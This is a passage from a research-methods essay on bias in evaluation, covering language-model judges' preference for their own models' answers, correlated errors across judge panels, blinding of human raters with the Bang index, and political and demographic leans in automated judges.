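Coyne's roles also explain why researchers use different words for this preference in people and in language models. Li and colleagues were studying judges that stand in for human evaluators, and nobody trained Gemini's student to suit Gemini's preferences, so a preference peculiar to one judge is a measurement error. The same would be true of people in that role. If developers use contractors' scores as evidence of what customers want, the contractors' particular preference for the model they trained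 is a reason to discount those scores.

### Comparing a judge with outsiders

Researchers have studied own-model preference most closely in language-model judges. A simple test is to check whether judges from other companies also score those models higher. In an appendix to their study of behavior under pressure, Petrova and Burden had three judges score about 450 of the same transcripts. All three scored Claude models higher than other models on a five-point scale: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.34 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 0.39, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 0.35. Claude Opus 4.5's result would look like favoritism by itself, but the other two judges gave Claude models a slightly larger advantage.

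The three judges used the scale differently, so the gaps aren't quite comparable. Claude's scores had a standard deviation of 1.39, compared with 1.54 for GPT-5.2 and 1.60 for Gemini. Dividing each gap by the judge's own spread gives roughly:

Claude's gap = 0.34 / 1.39 ≈ 0.245

outsiders' average gap = (0.39 / 1.54 + 0.35 / 1.60) / 2 ≈ 0.236

The difference is about 0.01, which matches the remaining bias that Petrova and Burden report. Competing models therefore shared nearly all of the preference that appeared to be favoritism in Claude. However, the test measured favoritism toward only one company's models, and other comparisons have found more bias.

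In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had four families of openly available models judge one another's answers. Each family was a set of related models from one developer, and each model judged answers from a relative but never its own. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, they found that all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others, made Qwen seem strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi seem unbiased, because it mostly tracked which family wrote the best answers.

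The preference was larger still in a study of medical advice. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight favored their own.

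It can be hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own answers is biased, as with Claude Opus 5. The other judges ranked its answers second on average, while it ranked them first almost every time, which gave it a bias of 0.97 places. It may have favored itself, or it may have been slightly better than the other judges at recognizing the best answer. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physician review of the answers, so their results measure how much the judges disagreed but not which judge was wrong.

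The choice between scores and ranks may partly explain why Ansari and colleagues found so much more self-preference than Petrova and Burden. When several answers are about equally good, a tiny preference can move one of them up a whole place. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other judges did. Petrova and Burden's judges also scored conduct against written criteria for each scenario, which left less room for taste. But scores can hide a preference when a judge marks everything harshly. This may be why GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did and still ranked them 2.22 places higher.

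*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth did so less often. The measure doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that passed nearly everything would seem to favor itself. Physicians had also judged the answers, but the researchers calculated this bias by comparing each model's verdicts with those of other models.

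### Labels, style and familiarity

Seeing the models' names doesn't explain the preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. When the researchers showed the judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. If the judges had been favoring a name they knew, the bias should have risen.

Labels can matter, though. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, the selections had no prose style of their own, but a simple program could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

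Without labels, the models' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, regardless of who had made it. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when the label said the selection was their own than when it said it was another model's. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

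The two studies used different labels, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Ansari and colleagues gave the judge the models' names, and a judge may not recognize its own name. Chae and colleagues told the judge outright that the work was its own. They also repeated their test on research proposals that another model had rewritten in one style. The label again raised the overall score, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

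Judges who couldn't see the labels favored their own answers when reading prose but not when reading lists of prewritten sentences. This suggests that something in the writing causes the preference, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that rewriting the answers to remove their style halved the bias. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity more directly, using each judge's text probabilities to calculate how predictable each answer was to it. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in their own family's answers as to those in other families' answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61 percent.

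Awuni and colleagues caution that their 61 percent figure is not a causal share, and that text may be familiar to a judge because it has qualities the judge rightly values. The figure therefore doesn't show that 61 percent of the preference is a bias toward familiar text. The same problem applies to Group A, which finds the A-model's short answers familiar partly because it chose answers like them, possibly for good reasons.

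### A baseline for bad judgment

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be favoring itself, or it may just be bad at spotting wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by finding questions that the judge had answered worse than a rival. They recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own inferior answer over the rival's better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again:

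self-preference = chance of voting for its own inferior answer − chance of voting for another model's inferior answer

The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 voted for its own wrong answers 62 percent of the time on a test of general knowledge. It also voted for other models' wrong answers about 43 percent of the time, so only 19 points were self-preference. An earlier method would have counted the full 62 percent as bias. The smallest Qwen model in that test voted for its own wrong answers 54 percent of the time, and only 3 points of that were self-preference. On news summaries, GPT-4 was more likely to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for its own inferior ones.

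Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias tended to be larger in larger models, which researchers are more likely to use as judges.

The researchers attribute the 89.6 percent to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions, and they found that judges were about as unsure when voting on other models' answers as on their own. But the subtraction would also remove some kinds of favoritism. If the replacement answer came from a model in the judge's family, any preference for that family's style would raise both numbers and cancel out. The same would happen with a mistake that both models had made. For someone choosing between models, a judge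 that rewards its own misconceptions is a problem even when they appear in another model's answers.

The researchers ran the test again using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar, though less precise. This suggests that the remaining 10.4 percent isn't due only to the judge treating its own wrong answer as correct. For questions without a checkable answer, they used other language models to decide which response was better, and they recommend using people in future.

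The researchers also had the judges reason step by step before voting, which is the closest these studies come to giving an evaluator more time. Compared with the baseline, this had an inconsistent effect on self-preference, and Qwen models often favored themselves more. An earlier study had reported that such reasoning reduces self-preference.

### When the outsiders share the same taste

Comparisons with outside judges may not rule out bias, because the outsiders may favor the same things for the same bad reasons. Petrova and Burden take the agreement of three companies' judges as a sign that the Claude models were better. But the three gaps would look the same if all three judges favored cautious, orderly answers and Claude models wrote them.

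There is good evidence that language-model judges share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

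The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

By the same measure, the human annotators' errors were much less alike. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. Some items were ambiguous, so an "error" sometimes just means disagreeing with most people.

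Other studies have found the same problem in different tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, and two different kinds of judge made nearly all the same confident errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this affects rankings because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given that answer itself, and so overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

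The shared taste can also be simply for longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average bias toward a judge's own answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of verbosity correlated much more strongly with the raw length of the response (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44).

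Outside judges are still useful despite this objection. Petrova and Burden set out to test whether Claude favored Claude models more than rival models did, and their comparison is good evidence that it didn't. It is much weaker evidence that the Claude models behaved better. The scores people gave to 50 of the transcripts are more useful for that question, since they correlated strongly with Claude's (0.84), but the researchers don't report whether those people also scored Claude models higher.

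Awuni and colleagues tested for bias by having two human annotators compare answers without knowing which models had written them. Accounting for the annotators' verdicts did not change the judges' preference for their own family, so it is unlikely that the judges were simply recognizing better answers. However, the annotators agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the pairs.

### Applying the tests to people

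The sizes of these biases don't carry over to human groups. Most of the judge models were reading text that they or a closely related model had written. Group A only chose between answers, which led to a much smaller bias in Li and colleagues' experiment. People also have loyalties to their party or ethnic group that no experiment on language models can measure.

In a study with only groups A and B, the only people outside group A who judge the A-model are those who trained its rival. A third group that trained neither model would provide a better comparison. If group A puts the A-model ahead by 10 points and the third group puts it ahead by 8, people with no stake in the model share most of group A's preference. If the third group sees no difference, the preference is specific to group A. It could still show that training succeeded if the question is about tone and the model is meant for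 group A.

Roytburg and colleagues' baseline could also be adapted for human judges. Researchers could collect questions that both models answer wrongly, and show group A each wrong answer beside the same correct one. Suppose group A picks the A-model's wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the B-model's 34 percent of the time (invented figures). Then most of group A's mistakes come from the difficulty of the questions, and the other 6 points are a preference for its own model. The researchers should also ask group A the questions beforehand. If the 6 points come mainly from people who already held the A-model's mistaken view, shared error is the likely reason.

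People can also reconsider over days and argue with someone who disagrees, which has no close equivalent in the experiments on language models. Group A could read the official rules on unemployment benefits, and group B could read an argument for brisk advice written by someone who has lost a job. Each group would rate the same answers again a week later. If group A no longer prefers the wrong answer about benefits and group B still wants sympathy, the researchers would have good reason to call group A's original preference a mistake and group B's a success.

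## Whether evaluators can be kept from knowing who trained the model

Blinding is meant to stop group A from scoring its own model higher out of loyalty. It prevents favoritism based on the model's label, but group A can still favor an answer for its content, even when that content includes a mistake that the group and its model share.

### What to hide

Evaluations of commercial models often hide the model's name, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did in their surveys, so that a company's reputation doesn't affect the ratings. The copies in a rater-influence study have no reputation, but evaluators still mustn't know which group trained each one.

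Hiding which group trained each model may not be enough if evaluators know the study's hypothesis. People who hear that they are comparing liberals' and conservatives' models will look for politics in the answers, and some will try to help their side. Researchers can tell evaluators beforehand only that they will compare answers from AI systems, and explain the rest afterward.

An evaluator's own part in the training is harder to hide from her. Someone who spent an afternoon rewarding short answers may recognize the resulting model. To rule this out, researchers have to recruit an evaluator who didn't help train it.

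### Running a blind comparison

A blind comparison of the A-model and the B-model could go like this:

1. Someone from neither group writes the test prompts before seeing any of the models' answers. Group A might otherwise choose questions that suit brisk advice.
2. The researchers recruit new members of both groups who gave none of the training feedback.
3. Software gives the models neutral names, such as K and T, at random for each evaluator. It also shuffles which answer comes first on every prompt.
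4. Evaluators score the answers. Nobody who deals with them, or who analyzes the scores, knows which model is which.
5. After the last score, evaluators learn that their own group trained one of the models and another group trained the other. They guess which is which and give a reason.

Clinical trials offer a precedent for several of these steps. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* compared a real device with a sham one, and a single employee held the key to the group labels until the analysis was complete. Patients also had to guess which device they had used and say why, and they could not answer "uncertain".

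Language-model judges need an extra precaution, because even neutral labels can affect them. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that the order and labels of items biased the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't help. Researchers should have the judge score each pair again with the order and labels reversed, and average the results.

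### Comparing the guesses with chance

Suppose 200 evaluators guess which model their own group trained, and 120 of them (60 percent) are right (all the figures in this example are invented). Pure guessing would give about 50 percent, with a margin of:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 7 percentage points

The 60 percent is outside the range of 43 to 57 percent, so the blinding was imperfect.

To find out whether this mattered, the researchers compare the scores of people who guessed right and wrong. Suppose those who guessed right preferred their own group's model by 12 points, and those who guessed wrong preferred it by 2. If loyalty explains the difference, it helped the group's own model when people guessed right and hurt it when they guessed wrong, because they were being loyal to the other group's model by mistake:

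taste + loyalty = 12

taste − loyalty = 2

Taste is then worth 7 points and loyalty 5. Loyalty raised the average preference among all 200 people by only 1 point, to 8, because some people's loyalty to the wrong model canceled most of its effect.

The weakness of this calculation is that an evaluator who liked model K's answers may conclude for that reason that her own group trained it. The two sets of scores would then differ even if nobody felt any loyalty, so the 5 points are probably an upper limit on the effect of loyalty. The reasons people give for their guesses can help distinguish a guess based on liking the answers ("I liked it better") from one based on recognizing the style ("it talks like my friends").

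### The Bang index

Trial statisticians have several formulas for summarizing such guesses. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of them. The one that Bang and others proposed in 2004 is easy to calculate:

Bang index = share who guess correctly − share who guess wrongly

The index is 0 if people do no better than chance, 1 if everyone is right and −1 if everyone is wrong. People who answer "don't know" count toward the total but as neither right nor wrong. For the 200 evaluators, the index is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the simple model above, this is also the fraction of loyalty that is included in the average score (0.2 × 5 = 1).

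In one of the real trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analyze, cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a human sonographer had made an initial interpretation. Of the 1,740 guesses about the AI's work, 557 were right, 427 were wrong and 756 were "don't know", which gives a blinding index of 0.07. Researchers often treat anything below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding, but these cutoffs are rules of thumb, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend reporting the index with its margin of error.

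An older index, from 1996, gives the most weight to "don't know" answers. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* reports that Bang and colleagues objected to this because people may say they don't know to seem balanced. Evaluators in a political study could easily have that motive.

Trials calculate the Bang index separately for each treatment, and one value alone can mislead. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, giving an index of 1, which looks like a complete failure of blinding. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also guessed that it was real, giving an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone believed they had received the real treatment, so the guesses revealed little about who had. Evaluators who see only one model might similarly credit any good answer to their own side, and researchers would notice only if they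 calculated the index for both models.

According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most trials never measure how well their blinding worked. Two recent studies that took care to blind the people who judged their models didn't measure this either.

### Two studies that hid the training method

In *SIPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a new way of tuning image and video generators on human preferences beat an older one. Twelve annotators who had no part in developing or training the models compared outputs for 200 prompts. They saw the models only under names such as "Model A", and the software randomized which output appeared on the left.

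The annotators could still have learned to recognize the older method, because it tended to produce halos around objects after long training. Yang and colleagues don't report asking them to guess the method. But the annotators had no obvious side to take, so recognizing it would probably have done less harm than in a study of rival groups. They were also all between 21 and 25, and blinding doesn't correct for any tastes they shared.

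The evaluators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) had a much greater stake in the result. Three teams of scholars spent about a year writing and selecting example answers that fitted a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The researchers trained one model with these examples and a baseline without them. The three team leads, who had helped develop the framework, then judged both models' answers, unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the model trained on the teams' examples in 51.3 percent of judgments and the baseline in 14.4 percent.

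Each of the three leads wrote 50 of the 150 test prompts and judged all 150, so it is possible to check whether they favored the new model on their own prompts. The table shows how often each lead preferred the new model to the baseline.

| Judge | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 64% | 18% | 24% |
| Team 2's lead | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Team 3's lead | 82% | 38% | 62% |

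Sencar and colleagues compared each lead's judgments on their own prompts with the same lead's judgments on the others' prompts and found no consistent favoritism. All three leads liked the new model best on Team 1's prompts, which distorts that comparison, but averaging across the three leads removes the distortion. On average, the new model won 57 percent of the time when leads judged responses to their own prompts and 49 percent when they judged responses to someone else's. This 8-point gap disappears in a second comparison, between the baseline and a model that had also learned from the teams' preferences, so there is little sign that leads favored the new model on their own prompts.

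A more serious problem is that the leads may have recognized the new model. Its answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers won more often. The framework asks for context and careful distinctions, so the leads may have been rewarding what they had set out to teach, but they may also have been rewarding length or their own work. Asking them to guess which model wrote each answer would have shown how often they recognized the new one, but the study doesn't report doing this. Because all three teams' examples went into the same model, the study couldn't test whether leads would favor a model trained by their own team over one trained by a rival team.

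### What a label can do

Blinding evaluators helps only if labels affect their judgments. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) provides some of the evidence on human raters. In the study, 153 people read short justifications for decisions, many of them about moral dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Other people had written some of the justifications, and GPT-3.5 models had written the rest. Participants said whether they agreed with each justification and guessed whether a person or a model had written it, with a small payment for each correct guess.

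Participants agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. In the most personal dilemmas, they agreed with the AI's justifications more than with people's, yet tended to think that people had written the ones they agreed with. Since participants were guessing the author, some may have decided that a justification came from a machine because they disliked it. Garcia and colleagues also describe earlier research on persuasive writing, in which revealing the source narrowed AI's lead over human writers without lowering the ratings of AI's work. People seem to have given human writers extra credit once they knew the source.

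Researchers can control the label completely when the judge is a language model. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on subjects such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The models rated each statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a named author, such as "a person from China" or another language model.

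Labeling a statement as an AI's work changed average agreement by less than one percentage point, but the supposed author's nationality could matter much more. When the supposed author was from China, the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Grok 2's fell by 14 points on international politics and o3-mini's by less than 3. Deepseek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to a person from China.

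Germani and Spitale think the models treated people as sharing their government's position and judged their statements against it. Grok 2 similarly lowered its score for a statement in favor of universal public healthcare from 95 percent to 0 when the author was American. The penalty was for saying something out of character, not simply for belonging to a disliked group. A judge told that conservatives had trained a model might likewise mark down its defense of rent caps, but not the same defense from a model trained by liberals.

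### When masking changes little

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It had seven models analyze invented violations of international law, each presented twice with the two countries swapping roles as aggressor and victim. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how unevenly each model had treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

The researchers tested whether Claude's own views of the countries affected the scores. In 1,050 pairs of responses, they replaced the countries' names, capitals, leaders and best-known places with terms such as "Country X". Scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or political tension, and by 0.05 for fictional countries, which had no real identity to hide. Knowing the countries therefore accounted for only about 0.20 points of the drop. The ranking of the seven models did not change.

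However, the score measures how unequal the treatment was, not which country benefited. Masking made more difference when Claude named the favored country. The share of cases favoring a country moved closer to 50 percent for 11 of 24 countries. That share fell from 78 to 50 percent for Israel and from 79 to 54 percent for the United States, but only from 82 to 72 percent for Ukraine. Abboud and colleagues can't tell whether masking removed Claude's prejudices or knowledge that Claude was right to use.

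The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a judge's overall scores can barely change while which side it favors changes a good deal. Rater-influence studies usually compare groups' models to find which is better, so the result about favored countries is more relevant to them. Masking also created a problem, because a second judge, GLM-4.7, tended to favor one of the two placeholder names.

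### When the answers give the source away

Abboud and colleagues also tested the masking by asking the judges to name the hidden countries. When they replaced only the countries' names, GLM-4.7 identified both countries in about 44 percent of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Removing the capitals, leaders and other clues reduced this to about 10 percent.

People can also use clues in the text to guess who wrote it. Garcia and colleagues' participants saw no labels, but they identified the author 64 percent of the time with the older of two GPT-3.5 models and 71 percent with the newer one. Their guesses depended on length, typing errors and the use of "I".

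Researchers can correct typing errors that might show who trained a model without losing anything important. But group A may recognize the A-model by its blunt advice, which group A's feedback taught it to give. If an editor softened the advice, evaluators might no longer know whose model it was, but they would also no longer be judging the effect of the training. The problem is worse with politics, because evaluators may recognize a model trained by conservatives as soon as it answers a question about abortion, and dropping all such questions would remove much of what the study was meant to measure.

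A better approach is to leave the answers alone and measure the label's effect separately. The researchers could show the same pairs of answers to three randomly chosen sets of group A's members, with correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. Suppose they prefer the A-model by 14 points with correct labels, by 4 with swapped labels and by 9 with none (invented figures). The label's effect is then (14 − 4) / 2 = 5 points. Because the labels are assigned at random, this estimate avoids the problem of people guessing who trained a model from which answers they like. However, some members may not believe a swapped label on an obviously partisan answer, and the researchers would have to reveal the deception afterward.

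If group A prefers the A-model by 9 points without labels, and its guesses about who trained each model are close to chance, the researchers can conclude that the preference came from the answers rather than from loyalty to the trainers. Whether the preference is a success or a bias still depends on the group's authority and on the facts.

If 85 percent guess correctly, the researchers can't tell how much of the 9 points is due to the advice and how much is due to the answers sounding like group A. They still know that group A likes these answers as they stand, which may be enough for a developer, because ordinary users will notice the same clues.

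## Whose judgments language-model judges reproduce

A language-model judge can favor one group's answers even when it isn't told who trained each model. Its developer tuned it on feedback from particular people, and if those people, like group A, preferred short, firm advice, the judge may rate the A-model's answers higher.

A judge that is neutral between the two groups should agree about equally well with each group's judgments of the same answers. It should also favor neither group when scoring control answers, which researchers write so that they know in advance how a fair judge should score them. Replacing it with another judge should not change the models' ranking.

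A judge can meet any one of these conditions and still not be neutral. It may agree equally with both groups because it agrees little with either. Agreement also depends on how much a group's members agree with one another. In Ali and colleagues' study, liberals agreed with one another about toxicity a little more than conservatives did, so even a fair judge would tend to match individual liberals more often. Researchers should therefore compare the judge's agreement with each group to how well one member of that group predicts the others.

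Replacing the judge reveals a bias only if the new judge doesn't share it. Abboud and colleagues had GLM-4.7 rescore every pair of responses that Claude had scored, and the ranking of the models held, so it probably didn't come from a bias specific to Claude.

### How a shared lean becomes a finding

In an invented example, the A-model and the B-model each answer 100 questions about unemployment benefits, and each gets 70 right. The judge has no answer key and, like group A, favors short, firm answers.

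| | A-model | B-model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge passes | 65 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Total passed | 74 | 69 |

The A-model appears 5 points more accurate, although the two are equally accurate. The judge was right about 173 of the 200 answers, or 86.5 percent. Most researchers would accept that as good validation, and it is slightly higher than the 85 percent agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the experts in Ali and colleagues' study.

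Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule:

reported difference = true difference + (judge's net error on the A-model − judge's net error on the B-model)

The net error is the number of wrong answers passed minus the number of right answers failed. It is 9 − 5 = +4 for the A-model and 6 − 7 = −1 for the B-model, which accounts for the whole gap of 5.

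A gap of 5 points could easily be chance with only 100 questions, but with 10,000 questions per model, the margin of error would be just over one point and the gap would look conclusive. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that more test questions make such a conclusion more precise without making it less biased. Training more copies wouldn't help either, since each would learn the same brisk style from group A's feedback. The judge has detected a real difference in style between the models, but the researchers would report it as a difference in accuracy.

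Crayton found a gap of this kind in a study of prompts, and the same arithmetic applies. An automatic scorer checked whether six models made unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of real cases it caught, was 0.916 out of 1. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt.

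In 300 matched cases judged by the scorer, models' rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher after a follow-up message expressing confidence in the models' knowledge than after a neutral one. The increase was 2.3 points when judged by the language model that Crayton used as a reference, and could be due to chance. The result therefore depended on the judge, but because the reference was also a language model, the difference doesn't show that the scorer was the one in error. The range of false flags is also uncertain because it comes from only 48 answers per prompt.

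### Three judges that agree and are off-center

Khetan and Khetan (2026) used control answers to check the panel of judges in *PoliticsBench*, a benchmark that puts eight models through role-play scenarios about subjects such as the minimum wage. Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the responses on ten traits, and a formula converts the scores into a number from −100 (right) to +100 (left). They chose these judges to span the political range they had seen in their results, with Grok furthest right, GPT furthest left and Claude near the middle.

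The judges then scored three control answers. The left-leaning one averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges clearly told left from right, but they put the balanced answer well to the left of zero and barely disagreed about it, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Across the benchmark, the kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

Khetan and Khetan take this high agreement as a sign that no single judge dominates the scores. That is fair, but judges can agree closely because they share a lean, and averaging doesn't remove it:

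average score = true score + lean the judges share + average of their individual leans

Adding judges tends to shrink the last term, because their individual leans partly cancel, but the lean they share stays the same size.

Some of the 15.5 points may come from the scoring formula instead of the judges. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, with a weight of 1. A balanced answer will nearly always have a lot of nuance and little certainty. If it scored 18 out of 20 for nuance, 4 for certainty and exactly 10 for everything else (invented scores), the formula would give:

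(18 − 10) × 0.875 − (4 − 10) × 1 = +13

So even judges with no lean could have put the balanced answer at +13. Replacing the judges would not fix this, because the new ones would use the same formula.

The judges were placing answers on a scale rather than choosing the better one, so the +15.5 doesn't show that they prefer left-wing answers either. Someone who sees a balanced answer as left-leaning may be to the right of it. The offset's effect on a rater-influence study depends on what the researchers measure. It cancels out if they measure how far apart the two models are, but it matters a great deal if they measure which model is closer to neutral. For example, a liberals' model at +10 and a conservatives' model at −10 are equally slanted, but adding 15.5 to each gives +25.5 and +5.5, so the conservatives' model would look much more neutral.

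Khetan and Khetan also remark that the judges penalized the right-leaning control strongly. It was 78 points from the balanced answer, compared with 35 for the left-leaning one. But the right-leaning answer may have been more extreme, and one control on each side isn't enough to tell.

### Whether a mixed panel helps

One response is to choose judges that lean in different directions, but it is hard to know which models differ. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality in the two encyclopedias, used Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral partly to get judges with different leanings. According to the audit, some studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models from several companies and found that all of them were left of center on two political questionnaires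 as well as on the Pew questions.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to its other political decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums. The nine models tested leaned left on the questionnaire, but their referendum votes were mostly centrist and cautious about change. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Researchers who want a politically mixed panel therefore need to measure how each judge scores answers instead of relying on its reputation or stated opinions.

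Even a panel of models from many companies may add little. Kohli found that nine judges together did not do significantly better than the best one alone. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the method had access to the correct answers. Kohli's tasks were not political, so the numbers may not carry over to political questions, but the limit probably does, because reweighting votes cannot add a point of view that none of the judges has.

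Checking a panel of language-model judges against people helps only if the check can detect a consistent difference between their ratings. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between three judges' average ratings of political stance and the ratings of three volunteers from the researchers' lab. That correlation is respectable given that the 100 answers came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, but it would be the same if the judges had placed every answer one step further left.

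### Demographic groups

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether language-model judges agree more with some demographic groups than with others. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts that people had already labeled. Two of the four tasks were about toxic comments, one was about offensive comments, and one was about the politeness of emails. The researchers counted how often each model gave exactly the same label as each person.

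The models' estimated probability of agreeing with any group was between 0.46 and 0.55, and the group they agreed with more varied by dataset. They agreed more with white people about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white people in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed among themselves about a text predicted whether a model would agree with them far better than their group did. Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresentation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

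Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how 23 openly available models rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in each group of annotators, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA. Most models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and all were closest to people with a college degree. Models were almost equally close to men and women. Among models tuned to follow instructions, the average gap in scores between White and Black annotators was 0.047, which on a five-point scale is equivalent to moving about 19 percent of the probability by one point.

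The measures explain part of the disagreement. Exact matching counts a judge that rates a comment 2 as equally wrong about someone who rated it 3 and someone who rated it 5. Brown and colleagues also put all non-white people in one group. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black annotators found comments more offensive than average while Asian annotators were close to the average, so combining the two groups would hide some of the difference.

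The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Both used the same collections of offensive comments and emails, and both found that models agreed more with white people on both tasks. The opposite result came from a dataset in which volunteers on a research website labeled the comments. The evidence on education is less clear, since Brown and colleagues' models agreed less with college-educated people about offensiveness. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models agree modestly more with white annotators on two tasks, but not a general rule about every task or every judge.

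GPT-4o mini, the judge in Ali and colleagues' study, agreed slightly less with men than with others about offensiveness. Even a small difference like this can matter when the effect under study is also small, and it could account for some of the 0.035 gap in toxicity between the models trained by women and those trained by men.

### Asking a judge to answer as someone else

Occhipinti and colleagues tried to correct a judge's tilt by adding a demographic profile to the prompt, so that the judge would rate answers as a member of a given group would. This brought models without instruction tuning closer to the judgments of every racial and gender group. For instruction-tuned models, which researchers normally use as judges, it made almost no difference on average because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

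The losses were largest for Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness. Telling a tuned judge to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but describing the annotator as Black raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but describing the annotator as a woman raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The judges' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that these groups take offense easily. Larger models did no better with the profiles, though the largest had 70 billion parameters and the leading commercial models might do better.

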